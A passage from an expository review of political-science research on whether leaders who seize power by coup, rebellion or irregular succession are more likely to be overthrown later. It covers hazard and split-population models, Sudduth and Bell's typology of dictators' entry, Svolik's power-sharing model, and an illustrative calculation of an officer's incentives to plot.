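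The country term is the main reason to doubt that the model has isolated the effect of entry. The model assumes that this term is unrelated to the measured characteristics, including how the leader took office. But if fragile countries produce more usurpers, the coefficient for entry absorbs some of the fragility that the country term should have captured. The term also has a single value for each country from 1919 to 2003, so it cannot reflect changes such as Spain's move from civil war in the 1930s to stable democracy by the 1990s. And the model omits the number of earlier coups in the country and the political power of its army, both of which could encourage seizures and later overthrows.

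A usurper's risk can also change after he takes power. Goemans estimates that in a transitional regime, a usurper who stays at peace has a 27 percent chance of irregular removal within three years. If he starts an international crisis in his first year and wins it, the estimated chance drops to 12 percent, slightly below that of a regular entrant at peace. Confounding affects this comparison too, since a ruler who can win a crisis abroad may already have had a firmer hold on his army.

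### Separating countries at risk from the rest

Models like Goemans's assume that any leader could fall irregularly if he stayed in office long enough, which is hard to believe of a country like Sweden. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) dropped this assumption in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, a forecasting project for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. Their monthly data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and included 45 irregular changes in about 26,000 country-months, or roughly one in every 580.

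Their split-population model has two equations. One estimates the probability that a country is at risk of irregular change at all in a given month, using slow-changing conditions such as income and state repression. The other estimates when a change will come if the country is at risk, using events that vary from month to month, such as protests. The forecast is the product of the two results. If the timing equation gives a 2 percent chance of irregular change this month, the forecast is 1.8 percent for a country that is 90 percent likely to be at risk and 0.02 percent for one that is 1 percent likely to be at risk. A model without the split would mix these two kinds of country and understate the danger in the kind more likely to be at risk.

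Nobody can directly observe whether a country is at risk, so Beger and colleagues infer it afterwards. They treat a period as at risk if it ended in an irregular change and as safe otherwise. A fragile country that avoided an irregular change by luck until the data ended therefore counts as safe. They accept this because irregular changes are so rare that most periods without one probably were safe.

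In the model of general instability, higher income per head makes a country less likely to be at risk, as Londregan and Poole would predict. The coefficient is −1.73, with a p-value of 0.01. If income had no effect, an estimate this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

Beger and colleagues expected irregular entry to make a country more likely to be at risk, but the estimate had the opposite sign (−20.04, p = 0.53). An estimate of this size could easily arise by chance, so it is not evidence that seizing power protects a leader. The other coefficients in the same equation are similarly large and imprecise, which suggests that the data were too thin to estimate them. The equations were fitted only to the years before 2010, which contain only some of the 45 changes. Manner of entry appears only in the equation for slow-moving risk, where a danger that fades within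 four years would be hard to detect.

The final forecasts combined seven models, each with a different theme, and gave more weight to those that had predicted well and differed from the others. The model of leaders' characteristics, which includes how they entered office, received less than 1 percent of the weight. Two others received 97 percent between them. One used repression, resistance and events in neighbouring countries, and the other used income, elections, protests and tension inside the government. In a test on later data, every month with an irregular change was paired with every month without one, and the combined model gave the month with the change a higher risk in 84 percent of the pairs.

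Thailand was among the five countries with the highest forecasts for April to September 2014. On 22 May, two weeks after Beger and colleagues delivered their report, the army seized power from a government elected in 2011. Conditions in the country were enough to indicate the danger, even without an irregular entry.

However, irregular entry could help forecast overthrows without causing them, just as a falling barometer predicts storms without producing them. It could also cause overthrows but add little to a forecast, if protests and splits in the government already reflect the trouble it creates.

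### What a causal test would need

The ideal test would assign seizures of power to countries at random. Since that is impossible, the nearest substitute is to compare coups that narrowly succeeded with coups that narrowly failed. In both groups, plotters had a motive and enough support to try. If luck decided the result, because one unit arrived late or a president was away, the two groups of countries should be similar on average in poverty, institutions, past coups and unmeasured conditions. A researcher could then follow whoever held power after each attempt and count how many in each group lost it irregularly within, say, five years.

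Meyersson compares successful with failed coup attempts to study how coups affect a country's development. Confounding is a problem here too, because weak institutions, a powerful army, social conflict and economic crises can all cause coups and also hold back development. The comparison reduces this problem because both kinds of attempt occur in countries where the risk of a coup was high. No published study appears to use this method to find out whether the new leader is himself overthrown.

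Such a study would need records of failed attempts, which Archigos does not contain, and enough detail on each to tell a close contest from a hopeless one. Without that detail, comparing successes with failures would make seizing power look safer than it is, because plotters who command more of the army are more likely to succeed and probably also more likely to keep power afterwards.

The leaders who survive failed coups are also an awkward comparison group. Many have been in office for years, and the risk of removal tends to fall with time, while every successful usurper is new to office. Some are usurpers themselves and would have to be left out. A failed coup may also change the survivor's risk by exposing his enemies or showing others that he is vulnerable. The difference in survival between the groups would therefore combine the effect of seizing power with the effects of being new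 to office and of having survived a coup attempt.

Statisticians sometimes get around confounding with an instrument, a factor that affects the outcome only by influencing the supposed cause. Chiozza and Goemans use a related method to separate two effects: fear of removal may lead a ruler to start a conflict, and the conflict may change his chance of removal. Their equations for removal include manner of entry and its interaction with time in office, but they take entry as given. Applying the method to entry would require something that makes a seizure more likely without otherwise making the next ruler less secure. Most obvious candidates, such as a recession or a defeat in war, fail that condition.

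Leaders' deaths from natural causes offer another comparison, because nobody chooses when the vacancy occurs and every successor is new to office. When Liberia's president died in 1971, the vice-president took over. Soldiers seized power in Guinea after the president died in December 2008, and within a year an aide shot and badly wounded their leader, Moussa Dadis Camara, who never resumed power. This comparison is still confounded, because although the timing of a president's death may be random, whether the army then allows a constitutional succession depends on the strength of the country's institutions.

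## Does it matter how power was seized?

Goemans's hazard model assigns the same added risk to every leader who seized power, whether he led a guerrilla army into the capital or removed the head of his own junta. Zhu's average of 5.4 years in office for coup leaders likewise combines those who abolished the old regime with those who kept it. Sudduth and Bell argue that such figures combine groups with very different prospects. In their account, a leader whose supporters overthrew an entire regime is safer from some threats, for some years, than a dictator who took office by the rules, but a leader who came to power through a dispute among insiders is not.

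If this argument is right, usurpers don't all face the same risk for breaking the rules. The risk depends partly on what the seizure revealed about who would fight for them.

### Entry as a signal of strength

A dictator stays in power as long as his supporters can defeat any group that his rivals could assemble. Competitive elections show roughly how many supporters each side has, but dictators rig elections or don't hold them, and people who dislike the ruler have good reason to hide it. Sudduth and Bell cite Susanne Lohmann's research on East Germany, where the government hid opinion polls that showed its support collapsing. According to Lohmann, the country could have become a democracy much earlier if the opposition had known its own strength.

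Weak and strong dictators alike hold parades, control the news and punish a few opponents as a warning, so rivals learn little about a ruler's strength from them. Game theorists call it pooling when both types of ruler send the same signal. Rivals can tell the two apart only by a signal that a weak ruler would lose too much by sending.

Overthrowing a regime by force is a signal of strength that a weak group cannot fake, because the leader's supporters have to risk prison or death and beat the old government's defenders. Rivals can infer that the same supporters would probably fight again to keep their leader in office. A rival who expects to lose that fight has less reason to start it.

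A reshuffle among insiders reveals much less. An officer who replaces his chief shows that he has the stronger following inside the ruling group, but also that the group is divided, which may encourage its enemies. An heir who takes over by the rules doesn't reveal much either, because loyalty to the old ruler need not pass to the new one. Sudduth and Bell give the example of Isabel Perón of Argentina, who succeeded her husband in 1974, faced several coup attempts and fell in less than two years. (She is not in their dataset, presumably because Argentina counted as a democracy at the time.)

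Their argument predicts that a leader is protected only from enemies who would have to defeat his supporters, such as rebels, mass protesters and officers who want to destroy the regime. An assassin doesn't have to defeat them. A young soldier shot Laurent Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2001, although Kabila's coalition was strong enough to install his son. A foreign army may be too powerful for any domestic coalition to matter. Colleagues who want the leader's job don't have to defeat his coalition because they belong to it.

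The signal should also become less informative with age. Fidel Castro's victory gave rivals better evidence of his strength in the early 1960s than it did forty years later. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan with the support of Islamists, but he later jailed their most prominent figure, Hassan al-Turabi, and came to depend on a different coalition from the one that had shown its strength in 1989.

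### Sorting 773 dictators

To test this, Sudduth and Bell used their data on 773 dictators who took power between 1950 and 2016. They count a government as non-democratic if its leaders do not win office in legitimate, contested elections. By this definition, 141 countries were non-democratic at some point in the period. They sorted the leaders by how they entered office, first into eight types and then into broader groups.

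| Type of entry | Leaders | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular selection or election | 259 | Regular | Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet Union |
| First selection or election | 172 | Regular | Raúl Castro, Cuba |
| Forced selection or election | 88 | Irregular reorganisation | Hosni Mubarak, Egypt |
| Reshuffling coup | 95 | Irregular reorganisation | Dimitrios Ioannidis, Greece |
| Regime-changing coup | 108 | Irregular replacement | Muammar Gaddafi, Libya |
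| Successful rebellion | 27 | Irregular replacement | Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua |
| Successful protest | 4 | Irregular replacement | Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran |
| Foreign installation | 20 | Separate | János Kádár, Hungary |

A first selection is a peaceful transfer without precedent in the regime, such as the handover from a founder to his heir. In a forced selection, the existing regime chooses the new leader, but only because an assassination, uprising or war has compelled it to. A coup is regime-changing if the new leader "significantly and immediately" alters political institutions or the nature of executive power, and reshuffling if he mostly preserves them.

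"Irregular" is therefore broader here than in Archigos. When soldiers killed Anwar Sadat in October 1981, his vice-president, Mubarak, succeeded him under Egypt's rules. Archigos codes his entry as regular, as it does Lyndon Johnson's. Sudduth and Bell code it as a forced selection, which groups Mubarak with officers who seized power in reshuffling coups.

The two datasets also disagree about how some leaders fell. Archigos attributes Mubarak's removal in 2011 to protest, while Sudduth and Bell call it a reshuffling coup. Archigos attributes Gaddafi's fall to rebels, while Sudduth and Bell attribute it to foreign powers. They make the same change for Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader who lost power in Afghanistan in 2001 after five years. These choices affect the test because a fall to rebels, unlike a fall to a foreign power, counts against their argument.

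Coups removed 149 leaders, 66 in regime-changing coups and 83 in reshuffling coups. Outsiders removed 125 leaders through regime-changing coups, protests and rebellions. Insiders removed 102, 83 through reshuffling coups and 19 through impeachment or a similar legal procedure. Assassins and foreign states removed another 43.

### An advantage over outsiders that fades

Sudduth and Bell use a multinomial logit model to estimate the chances of six outcomes for each year a leader is in office: staying in power, removal by outsiders, removal by insiders, removal by an assassin or foreign state, voluntary resignation, and natural death. The model treats the five ways of leaving office as competing risks, and the six probabilities add up to 100 percent.

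The main model uses 3,613 yearly observations and excludes the 93 leaders classed as placeholders. It allows for income, economic growth, civil war, results in foreign wars, the size of the armed forces, the leader's age and the kind of dictatorship. Leaders who replaced a regime are the standard of comparison. The regular entrant's odds of removal by outsiders, relative to theirs, are:

odds ratio = exp(1.885 − 0.510 × ln T)

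Here T is the year in office, and the odds are the chance of removal by outsiders divided by the chance of staying in power. For leaders who entered by irregular reorganisation, the two numbers are 2.575 and 0.776. The table gives the resulting ratios.

| Year in office | Regular entry compared with replacement | Reorganisation compared with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
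| 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

If a regular entrant has a 4 percent chance of falling to outsiders in his first year, a similar leader who replaced a regime would have a chance of about 0.6 percent, and one who entered by reorganisation about 8 percent. These estimates are imprecise. The ratio of 6.6 between the first two risks has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 24, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

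The advantage over regular entrants stops being statistically significant after about nine years, and the advantage over reorganisation entrants after about eight. The estimated ratios are still a little above two by then, but few leaders last that long, which makes a difference of that size hard to tell from chance.

The gap closes mainly because leaders who replaced a regime become more vulnerable. The model's coefficients imply that their odds of removal by outsiders roughly quadruple between the first and ninth years, while those of regular entrants rise by less than a third. That fits the idea that a signal loses its value over time. It also adds to Goemans's finding that a usurper's extra risk shrinks with time, because the risk of removal by outsiders can grow while the total risk falls. Samuel Doe, whose 1980 coup Sudduth and Bell class as regime-changing, fell to rebels after ten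 years.

Splitting the groups into their parts gives the argument some support but also exposes a weakness. In the first year, successful rebels and protesters have about an eighth of a regular entrant's odds of being removed by outsiders, and leaders of regime-changing coups have about a sixth. Signalling theory predicts this similarity because both kinds of leader have visibly beaten a regime.

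The reorganisation group is much less uniform. In their first year, leaders who entered by reshuffling coup have about 1.1 times a regular entrant's odds of removal by outsiders, which is practically no difference, while leaders who entered by forced selection have 4.3 times those odds. The group's high risk therefore comes mostly from leaders like Moses Blah, the vice-president who took over Liberia in 2003 when a rebellion drove out Charles Taylor. Such leaders inherit the crisis that removed their predecessors, so they would be in danger regardless of what their entry revealed about their strength. Sudduth and Bell acknowledge this when they describe many of these selections as desperate attempts to avoid a crisis.

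The estimates show no general protection from assassins, foreign states or insiders for leaders who replaced a regime. In the first year, a regular entrant's odds of removal by insiders are about 1.4 times those of a leader who replaced a regime, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.3. Because that interval includes a threefold advantage for leaders who replaced a regime, the result does not prove that they have no protection.

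The way exits are coded adds to the doubt. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out of the Soviet leadership in 1964, but the dataset records a voluntary resignation. If other removals like this are also miscoded, leaders who entered office regularly in party dictatorships will look safer from their colleagues than they were, and the comparison will understate any protection that replacing a regime provides.

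From about the third year, leaders who replaced a regime have a significantly lower risk of removal by insiders than those who entered by reorganisation. Sudduth and Bell give this difference little weight because a signal should work best at the start. Other causes may explain it, such as the removal of rivals or the need for leaders who came from a divided ruling group to keep governing with it.

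In their introduction, Sudduth and Bell say that leaders who replaced a regime are three to five times less likely to be "forced from power" than those who came to power by reorganising one. Their results support this only for removal by outsiders. Insiders removed nearly as many leaders as outsiders did, so the reduction in a leader's total risk of removal must be smaller.

### Two kinds of coup and the coup trap

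The coup trap seems to conflict with the claim that some coups protect the leader. Sudduth and Bell reconcile the two by distinguishing between kinds of coup, both when leaders take office and when they lose it. The table shows the coefficients of their simpler models as odds ratios, with leaders who did not enter by coup as the comparison group.

| Leader entered by | Odds of falling to a regime-changing coup | Odds of falling to a reshuffling coup |
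|---|---|---|
| Regime-changing coup | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Reshuffling coup | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Only two of the estimates, 0.17 and 2.2, differ significantly from 1. A leader who took power by destroying the old regime is much less likely than others to lose it in the same way, while one who took power in a reshuffling coup has about twice the usual odds of losing it in another. These results suggest that the coup trap is a series of reshuffling coups.

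In Bolivia, Alfredo Ovando took power in September 1969, Juan José Torres in October 1970, Hugo Banzer in August 1971, Juan Pereda in July 1978 and David Padilla that November. Sudduth and Bell code all five entries as reshuffling coups. The first four men each lost office to a reshuffling coup, and Padilla left voluntarily in 1979.

The extra risk after a reshuffling coup is significant only after a leader's first two years, which makes a brief crisis an unlikely explanation. A lasting split in the army could still explain it, so separating the two kinds of coup shows which kind carries the extra risk, but not whether the first coup causes the second.

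Regime-changing coups have sometimes come in runs too. In Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, Saye Zerbo took power in one in November 1980 and two years later lost it in another. His successor, Jean-Baptiste Ouédraogo, lasted nine months before a reshuffling coup removed him. Forty years later in the same country, Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew an elected government and soon fell to Ibrahim Traoré, a member of his own junta. A show of strength to outsiders does not protect a leader against that kind of threat.

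### Is the signal what protects them?

Sudduth and Bell's theory is about deterrence, but they observe removals. Leaders who replaced a regime could be removed less often because rivals read the signal and make fewer attempts, or because rivals make just as many attempts but these leaders' strong armies defeat more of them. Doe faced numerous coup attempts and survived them for a decade, so his violent entry evidently did not deter everyone. A test of the signalling argument would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

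Part of the result may also follow from the definitions. Just after a successful rebellion, the strongest group of outsiders in the country has become the government. If one of its commanders then removes another, that counts as a reshuffle, although the same men would have counted as outsiders a year earlier. The rebels may also have killed or exiled the old regime's best organisers. Outsiders would then pose less danger for a while even if nobody had learned anything about the new leader's support.

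Other work supports the general idea that violent contests reveal information. Timoneda and co-authors treat failed coups as such contests and find, in data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, that rulers rapidly concentrate power after surviving one. But they measure how much power the ruler holds, not whether he is less likely to fall afterward.

A more basic worry is that coders may be influenced by knowing how long a leader lasted. A leader who falls within months has little time to change his country's institutions, so his coup may look like a reshuffle when it might have looked like the founding of a new regime had he lasted. The requirement of immediate change should limit this problem. Two coders working independently also reached 97 percent agreement at the first attempt, but they could still share this bias if both knew what happened later.

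Such judgements can lead to opposite codings of similar takeovers, as in Greece and Egypt. Colonels led by Georgios Papadopoulos seized power in Greece in April 1967 and made a civilian, Konstantinos Kollias, prime minister. Sudduth and Bell code Kollias's entry as a regime-changing coup and Papadopoulos's takeover that December as a first selection, which counts as regular. In Egypt, the army under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed the elected president in July 2013 and installed a judge, Adly Mansour, as a civilian front man. Sudduth and Bell code Mansour's entry as a first selection and al-Sisi's as a regime-changing coup, dated to June 2014, when he took office after winning an election.

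Papadopoulos fell to a reshuffling coup in 1973, while al-Sisi was still in power when the data ended, so the regime-changing label went to the officer who lasted. Two cases cannot establish a bias toward giving that label to leaders who last, and a third case points the other way. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and the Ba'ath Party took power in Iraq in July 1968 in what Goldring (2023) calls a regime change coup. Sudduth and Bell call it a reshuffle, even though al-Bakr ruled for eleven years and his party for thirty-five.

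A label based on who carried out the coup would be less open to hindsight. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz distinguish coups "from above", by leading officers within the ruling elite, from coups "from below", by middle and lower ranks outside it. A coder can usually establish the plotters' ranks without knowing what they did in power. Doe's coup, for example, would be easy to classify because he was a master sergeant. These categories don't measure the same thing as regime change, but if the protective effect also appeared among coups from below, hindsight would be a less likely explanation for it.

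Because there are few rebels and protesters, how each leader is classified matters more. The 27 successful rebels include Abel Muzorewa, who headed the government of Zimbabwe Rhodesia for seven months in 1979. He had won an election that the main guerrilla movements boycotted, and they went on fighting him. Luís Cabral of Guinea-Bissau and Sam Nujoma of Namibia also count as rebels, but Ahmed Ben Bella, who led Algeria from 1962 after a long war of independence, does not.

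Only four leaders in the data entered office through protest, too few for Sudduth and Bell to analyse separately. They are Khomeini, Petre Roman of Romania, Sirr al-Khatim al-Khalifa of Sudan and Sanya Dharmasakti of Thailand. Roman lost office to protest in less than two years, the kind of removal that his entry should have deterred. Leaders who win power through protest and then hold democratic elections drop out of the data, so these four are an unusual selection of protest entrants.

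Excluding placeholders is also problematic, since some may look like caretakers only because they were removed so quickly. The main findings hold when these leaders are included, but an unlabelled column in Sudduth and Bell's appendix appears to mark the excluded leaders, and it includes Khomeini, who held power for ten years, and al-Bakr. If so, the analysis omits two of the more durable usurpers in the dataset. The data are public (Sudduth 2023, *Replication Data for: The Rise Predicts the Fall*), so other researchers can recode disputed cases and rerun the models.

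Goemans found that usurpers in autocracies were more than three times as likely as regular entrants to fall irregularly in their first year. This is compatible with evidence that some usurpers can be safer than regular entrants, because he combined every kind of irregular entry and every kind of forced removal. His estimated effect is also greatest in the first days and weeks, and Sudduth and Bell leave out placeholders and leaders who lasted less than a week.

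Their comparison of dictators only with other dictators also hides some of the danger that a seizure creates, as it would in Pinochet's case, and their controls hide more. In their model, dictators with a ruling party have about an eighth of the odds of being removed by outsiders that those without one have, and military rule is associated with about twice the odds of removal by insiders. An officer who seizes power, bans the parties and governs through a junta takes on both risks, but the model compares him with a regular entrant who also has no party and rules through the army.

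### Revolutionary regimes

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way give a different reason why some violent seizures lead to secure rule. They study regimes that came to power through violent struggle from below and then tried to transform society, including those of the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran. Several lasted many decades, despite economic disasters and the deaths of their founders.

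Levitsky and Way attribute the durability of revolutionary governments to what happens after they seize power. These governments confiscate land, attack religious institutions or threaten their neighbours, and so provoke civil or foreign war. Some are destroyed in these wars. Those that survive tend to have united leaders, because division was dangerous during the war, and they tend to control an army and police force that the revolutionaries built themselves. They have also usually destroyed the power of the landowners, churches and old officer corps that might have organised an opposition.

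Like Sudduth and Bell's, this account implies that overthrowing a whole regime can make later overthrow less likely, but it predicts a different pattern. A signal fades within a decade, whereas a loyal army and a cohesive party can last for generations. These institutions should also protect the regime from coups by its own officers. A coup by a few officers should bring little of this benefit, however much it changes the constitution, because it involves no mass movement or long war.

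The evidence on rebels offers a little support for both views. Rebels are hardly better protected against removal by outsiders than the leaders of regime-changing coups, which favours signalling. Their odds of removal by insiders in the first year are about a tenth of a regular entrant's, while the leaders of regime-changing coups have no clear advantage against insiders. Rebels are also significantly more likely than regular entrants to die naturally in office. The result for insiders is only weakly significant, and the estimated advantage disappears by about the eighth year, whereas lasting institutions would be expected to preserve it. The model includes at most 27 rebels, too few to decide between the two views.

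Survivorship bias also complicates the case for revolutionary institutions. War may make regimes cohesive, or it may destroy those that were not already cohesive, and the survivors would look much the same either way. Pol Pot took power in Cambodia by rebellion in 1975, and Vietnam drove him out less than four years later.

Levitsky and Way are also explaining how long regimes last, and a regime can outlive its leader. Cabral's party came to power in Guinea-Bissau after more than a decade of guerrilla war against Portugal. In November 1980 his prime minister, João Bernardo Vieira, who had been a leading commander in the movement, removed him in a reshuffling coup. Vieira then ruled until 1999.

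## Who removes leaders who seized power, and why?

People who hold a post in the state or serve in its army carry out most forced removals of leaders. Goemans and colleagues record who carried out 501 such removals after 1918. João Bernardo Vieira, for example, already had a following in both the government and the army when he overthrew Luís Cabral.

| Who removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
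| The military | 260 | 52% |
| Rebels | 54 | 11% |
| A foreign state, by force or threat | 45 | 9% |
| Other government actors | 42 | 8% |
| Rivals in a power struggle within the military | 32 | 6% |
| Popular protest | 31 | 6% |
| Lone assassins | 24 | 5% |
| Other means | 13 | 3% |

Soldiers carried out 292 of these removals, counting power struggles within the military. Soldiers and other government actors together carried out 334, or two-thirds. Archigos records foreign support in 7 of the 302 removals by the military or other government actors, compared with 11 of the 54 by rebels, though the coders may have missed covert support.

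The table covers all leaders, not only usurpers, and includes elected presidents such as Salvador Allende. No published breakdown by manner of entry appears to exist, though a researcher could compute one from the University of Rochester's version 4.1 of Archigos. Of the 374 irregular exits in Zhu's study, 128 were not coups. Even if all 128 of those leaders were usurpers, coups would still have removed 30 of the 158 usurpers who fell irregularly, so the true number could be anywhere between 30 and 158.

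Figures for dictators alone are more relevant to leaders who seized power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Insiders still predominate among dictators who had lasted at least a year.

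These figures depend heavily on who counts as an insider. Svolik includes anyone in the ruler's inner circle, the government or the forces that carry out repression. By that definition, Samuel Doe was an insider in 1980 because he served in the Liberian army, although as a master sergeant he had no share in governing. Sudduth and Bell attribute regime-changing coups to outsiders, so insiders account for 38 percent of forced removals in their data. Counting those coups as insider removals would raise the share to 62 percent. Soldiers and officials therefore remove most dictators who fall by force, but the ruler's own partners may remove fewer than half.

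Some removals by outsiders succeed only because insiders let them. Svolik counts Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania among the dictators who fell to a popular uprising. When protests spread across the country in December 1989, the army refused to keep using force against the population, and Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days.

Insiders often remove leaders without violence. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, report that almost half of all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military, but only about a third involved overt violence.

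### Why allies become rivals

Svolik explains the danger from insiders with a model first published in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). It starts from the fact that a dictator rarely controls enough resources to govern alone. He needs the support of generals, ministers and party officials, and promises them a share of power in return.

A court might enforce an agreement between a president and his partners in a democracy, but a dictatorship has no independent authority that can make the dictator keep his promises to his allies. They know he will be tempted to take back what he has granted as soon as he safely can, and their only effective punishment is to replace him.

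A ruler's allies can punish a power grab with a coup, but it is hard for them to judge when to do so because they cannot fully observe what he is doing. If he transfers the commander of a garrison near the capital, he may be filling a vacancy or preparing to dominate them. If they react to every suspicious move, they will sometimes risk their lives against a ruler who had planned nothing, but if they wait for proof, they may lose the means to resist. Because a coup might also fail, they are likely to tolerate a small grab for power.

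Each successful power grab makes the next one easier, because it leaves the ruler stronger and his allies weaker. Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and an established autocrat once he has gained so much power that they no longer can. Svolik expects few rulers to become established, because every attempt to gain more power could provoke a coup.

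In this account, allies pose the greatest danger early, when the ruler has had little time to accumulate power at their expense. The danger later falls both because some rulers lose office while their allies can still remove them and because some survivors become too powerful for their allies to remove.

A usurper can become established, as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria. His faction of the Ba'ath Party took power in 1970, and he died in office nearly thirty years later. His son Bashar had an easier start when he succeeded him in 2000. Svolik describes how Hafez spent his last years eliminating potential challengers and building a coalition of old comrades, business elites and party officials to support the succession. Few usurpers have anyone to do this for them before they take office.

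Other long-serving dictators also fit the model, since none of them lost power to his inner circle. A foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. But calling them established explains little if the main evidence is that their allies never removed them. A proper test would measure a ruler's control over appointments, money and armed units at one date, then use it to predict whether insiders remove him later.

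The overall decline in risk is easier to document. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi 2014) covers 15 sub-Saharan African countries from 1960 to 2004. Leaders had about a 17 percent chance of losing office in their first year, and those who reached their tenth year had about half that risk. These figures include all leaders, however they entered or lost office, so they show only that the timing roughly fits Svolik's model.

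It is also unclear whether leaders who seized power face more danger from allies than other dictators do. Sudduth and Bell found extra danger from insiders for leaders who took power in reshuffling coups, which keep the regime in place, but not for leaders who had replaced a regime.

### An insider's calculation

Suppose that a colonel helped the ruler to seize power and now commands the capital's garrison. All the numbers in this example are invented. His present share of power is worth 20 to him. Becoming ruler would be worth 100, and a failed plot would cost him 40 through prison, exile or death. If a plot has a chance p of success, its value to him is:

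100p − 40(1 − p) = 140p − 40

Plotting is better than loyalty if this exceeds 20, which requires a chance of success above about 43 percent.

| Ruler's position | Plot's chance of success | Value of plotting | Value of loyalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly in power | 50% | 30 | 20 | Plot |
| Has put a loyal officer in charge of a second unit | 30% | 2 | 20 | Stay loyal |
| Established | 10% | −26 | 5 | Stay loyal |

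In the last row, the ruler has cut the colonel's share from 20 to 5. The colonel resents this but can no longer do anything about it. He would have done better to act in the first year, when he still had an even chance.

The ruler could try to keep the colonel loyal in that first year by offering him a share of 35, which is more than the plot is worth. But nobody can enforce the promise, and once the ruler is established, he can cut the share to 5. If the colonel thinks there is only an even chance that the ruler will keep his word, the offer is worth 20 to him (half of 35 plus half of 5), and he still prefers to plot. The ruler would have to offer more than 55 to change his mind. An enforceable promise of 35 would have left the colonel better off than plotting and spared the ruler an even chance of overthrow.

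Harsher punishment will not always deter the colonel. If the punishment for a failed plot were 100 instead of 40, he would need a 60 percent chance of success before plotting. But if he hears that the ruler is about to arrest him anyway, he would expect the same punishment for staying loyal as for a failed plot, so any chance of success is worth taking.

### The guardianship dilemma

A colonel is dangerous to a ruler because he commands troops that the ruler needs for protection. If the ruler keeps those troops too weak to seize the palace, they might also be too weak to defend it against rebels or a hostile crowd. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma.

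In Niger, Abdourahamane Tiani commanded the presidential guard when it detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Three years later, Tiani had to replace his armed forces chief after a mutiny.

The dilemma should be worst for rulers who rely on soldiers to control a population that does not accept them. Gehlbach and colleagues review models in which an army that represses the population for the government can then demand concessions from it and perhaps overthrow it. A usurper who cannot win an election is likely to need such an army.

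The number of leaders whom soldiers have removed is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. Soldiers would probably carry out most coups anyway, because in most countries few other people have heavy weapons. To show that protection itself creates danger, researchers would need to track what happens to rulers after they strengthen their armies. Even that evidence could mislead, since a ruler may strengthen his army because he already fears a coup.

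Soldiers in Burkina Faso overthrew both Kaboré and Damiba, blaming them for how badly the war against insurgents was going. The war did not keep the army loyal, as a serious enemy might be expected to do because officers who seize power must then fight that enemy themselves.

### Does a seizure set a precedent?

A usurper can hardly tell his partners that the rules forbid a coup. By this argument, his own seizure invites the next one.

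A model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, offers some theoretical support. Members of a ruling group share the spoils in proportion to their power, and any subgroup with more power than the rest can eliminate them. In a group of two, the stronger member therefore eliminates the weaker. In larger groups, the survivors cannot credibly promise not to eliminate more members later.

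Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The first two could combine to eliminate the third, but the weakest refuses because he would be the next victim. No member alone can defeat the other two, so the group is stable.

A fourth member with a power of 10 is stronger than any two of the others, so they have reason to fear any smaller group that includes him. The other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to eliminate him, after which they form the same stable group as before. Acemoglu and co-authors compare him to Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death in 1953. If a fifth member with a power of 20 joins the original four, the group of five is stable. This fifth member represents Stalin, whose presence had kept the others from turning on Beria.

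The model explains why people who have removed one ruler cannot trust one another, but a past seizure makes no difference in it, because the members know from the start that any of them will eliminate the others if he benefits from it. Fear of the next purge can even keep a group together, as when the weakest of the three refuses to join a plot. A precedent matters only if people had doubted that force would work or that the country would accept the result. In a country with a long history of coups, few people would doubt either.

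The historical evidence for an effect of precedent is also weak. In Sudduth and Bell's data, the extra risk after a reshuffling coup appears only later, although a precedent should have its strongest effect just after the seizure. Leaders who take power in regime-changing coups are less likely than others to fall in the same way, even though these coups are more dramatic precedents. Goemans's finding of greater danger in the early years is more consistent with an effect of precedent, but it has other possible explanations.

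### Finding partners for a plot

The colonel's chance of success depends on what other commanders do. Suppose it is 50 percent if two of them join him and 10 percent if he acts alone. With the values used above, the plot is worth 30 to him with their help and −26 without it. If the other two face similar choices, each will join only if he expects the others to do so, and all three may revolt or stay loyal together even if their grievances are the same in both cases.

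Members of a ruler's inner circle cannot easily find out whether their colleagues would help remove him, because asking is dangerous. A colleague may report the conversation to win favour, or may prefer to let others take the risk and then share the benefits. A ruler can therefore survive even when most of his inner circle want him gone.

A successful coup makes the next one easier to organize, because the plotters have learned whom they can trust and which units will obey them, and they keep those connections afterward. Ibrahim Traoré supported the coup that brought Damiba to power, then replaced him eight months later. Traoré's soldiers announced the change on state television, so wavering units would have known that others had already turned against Damiba.

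Theorists have studied coordination more closely among protesters than among officers. Gehlbach and colleagues review models in which a small protest reveals hidden discontent and encourages more people to join. The same reasoning should apply to officers, but evidence is scarce because plotters hide what they are doing and abandoned plots usually leave no public record.

### Ministers who stay too long

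Records of cabinet appointments are one of the few systematic sources on these rivalries. Francois and colleagues used annual yearbooks to list the ministers of the 15 African countries in their study, which include Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. They calculated a minister's chance of dismissal in each year under the same leader, excluding ministers who lost their posts because the leader fell.

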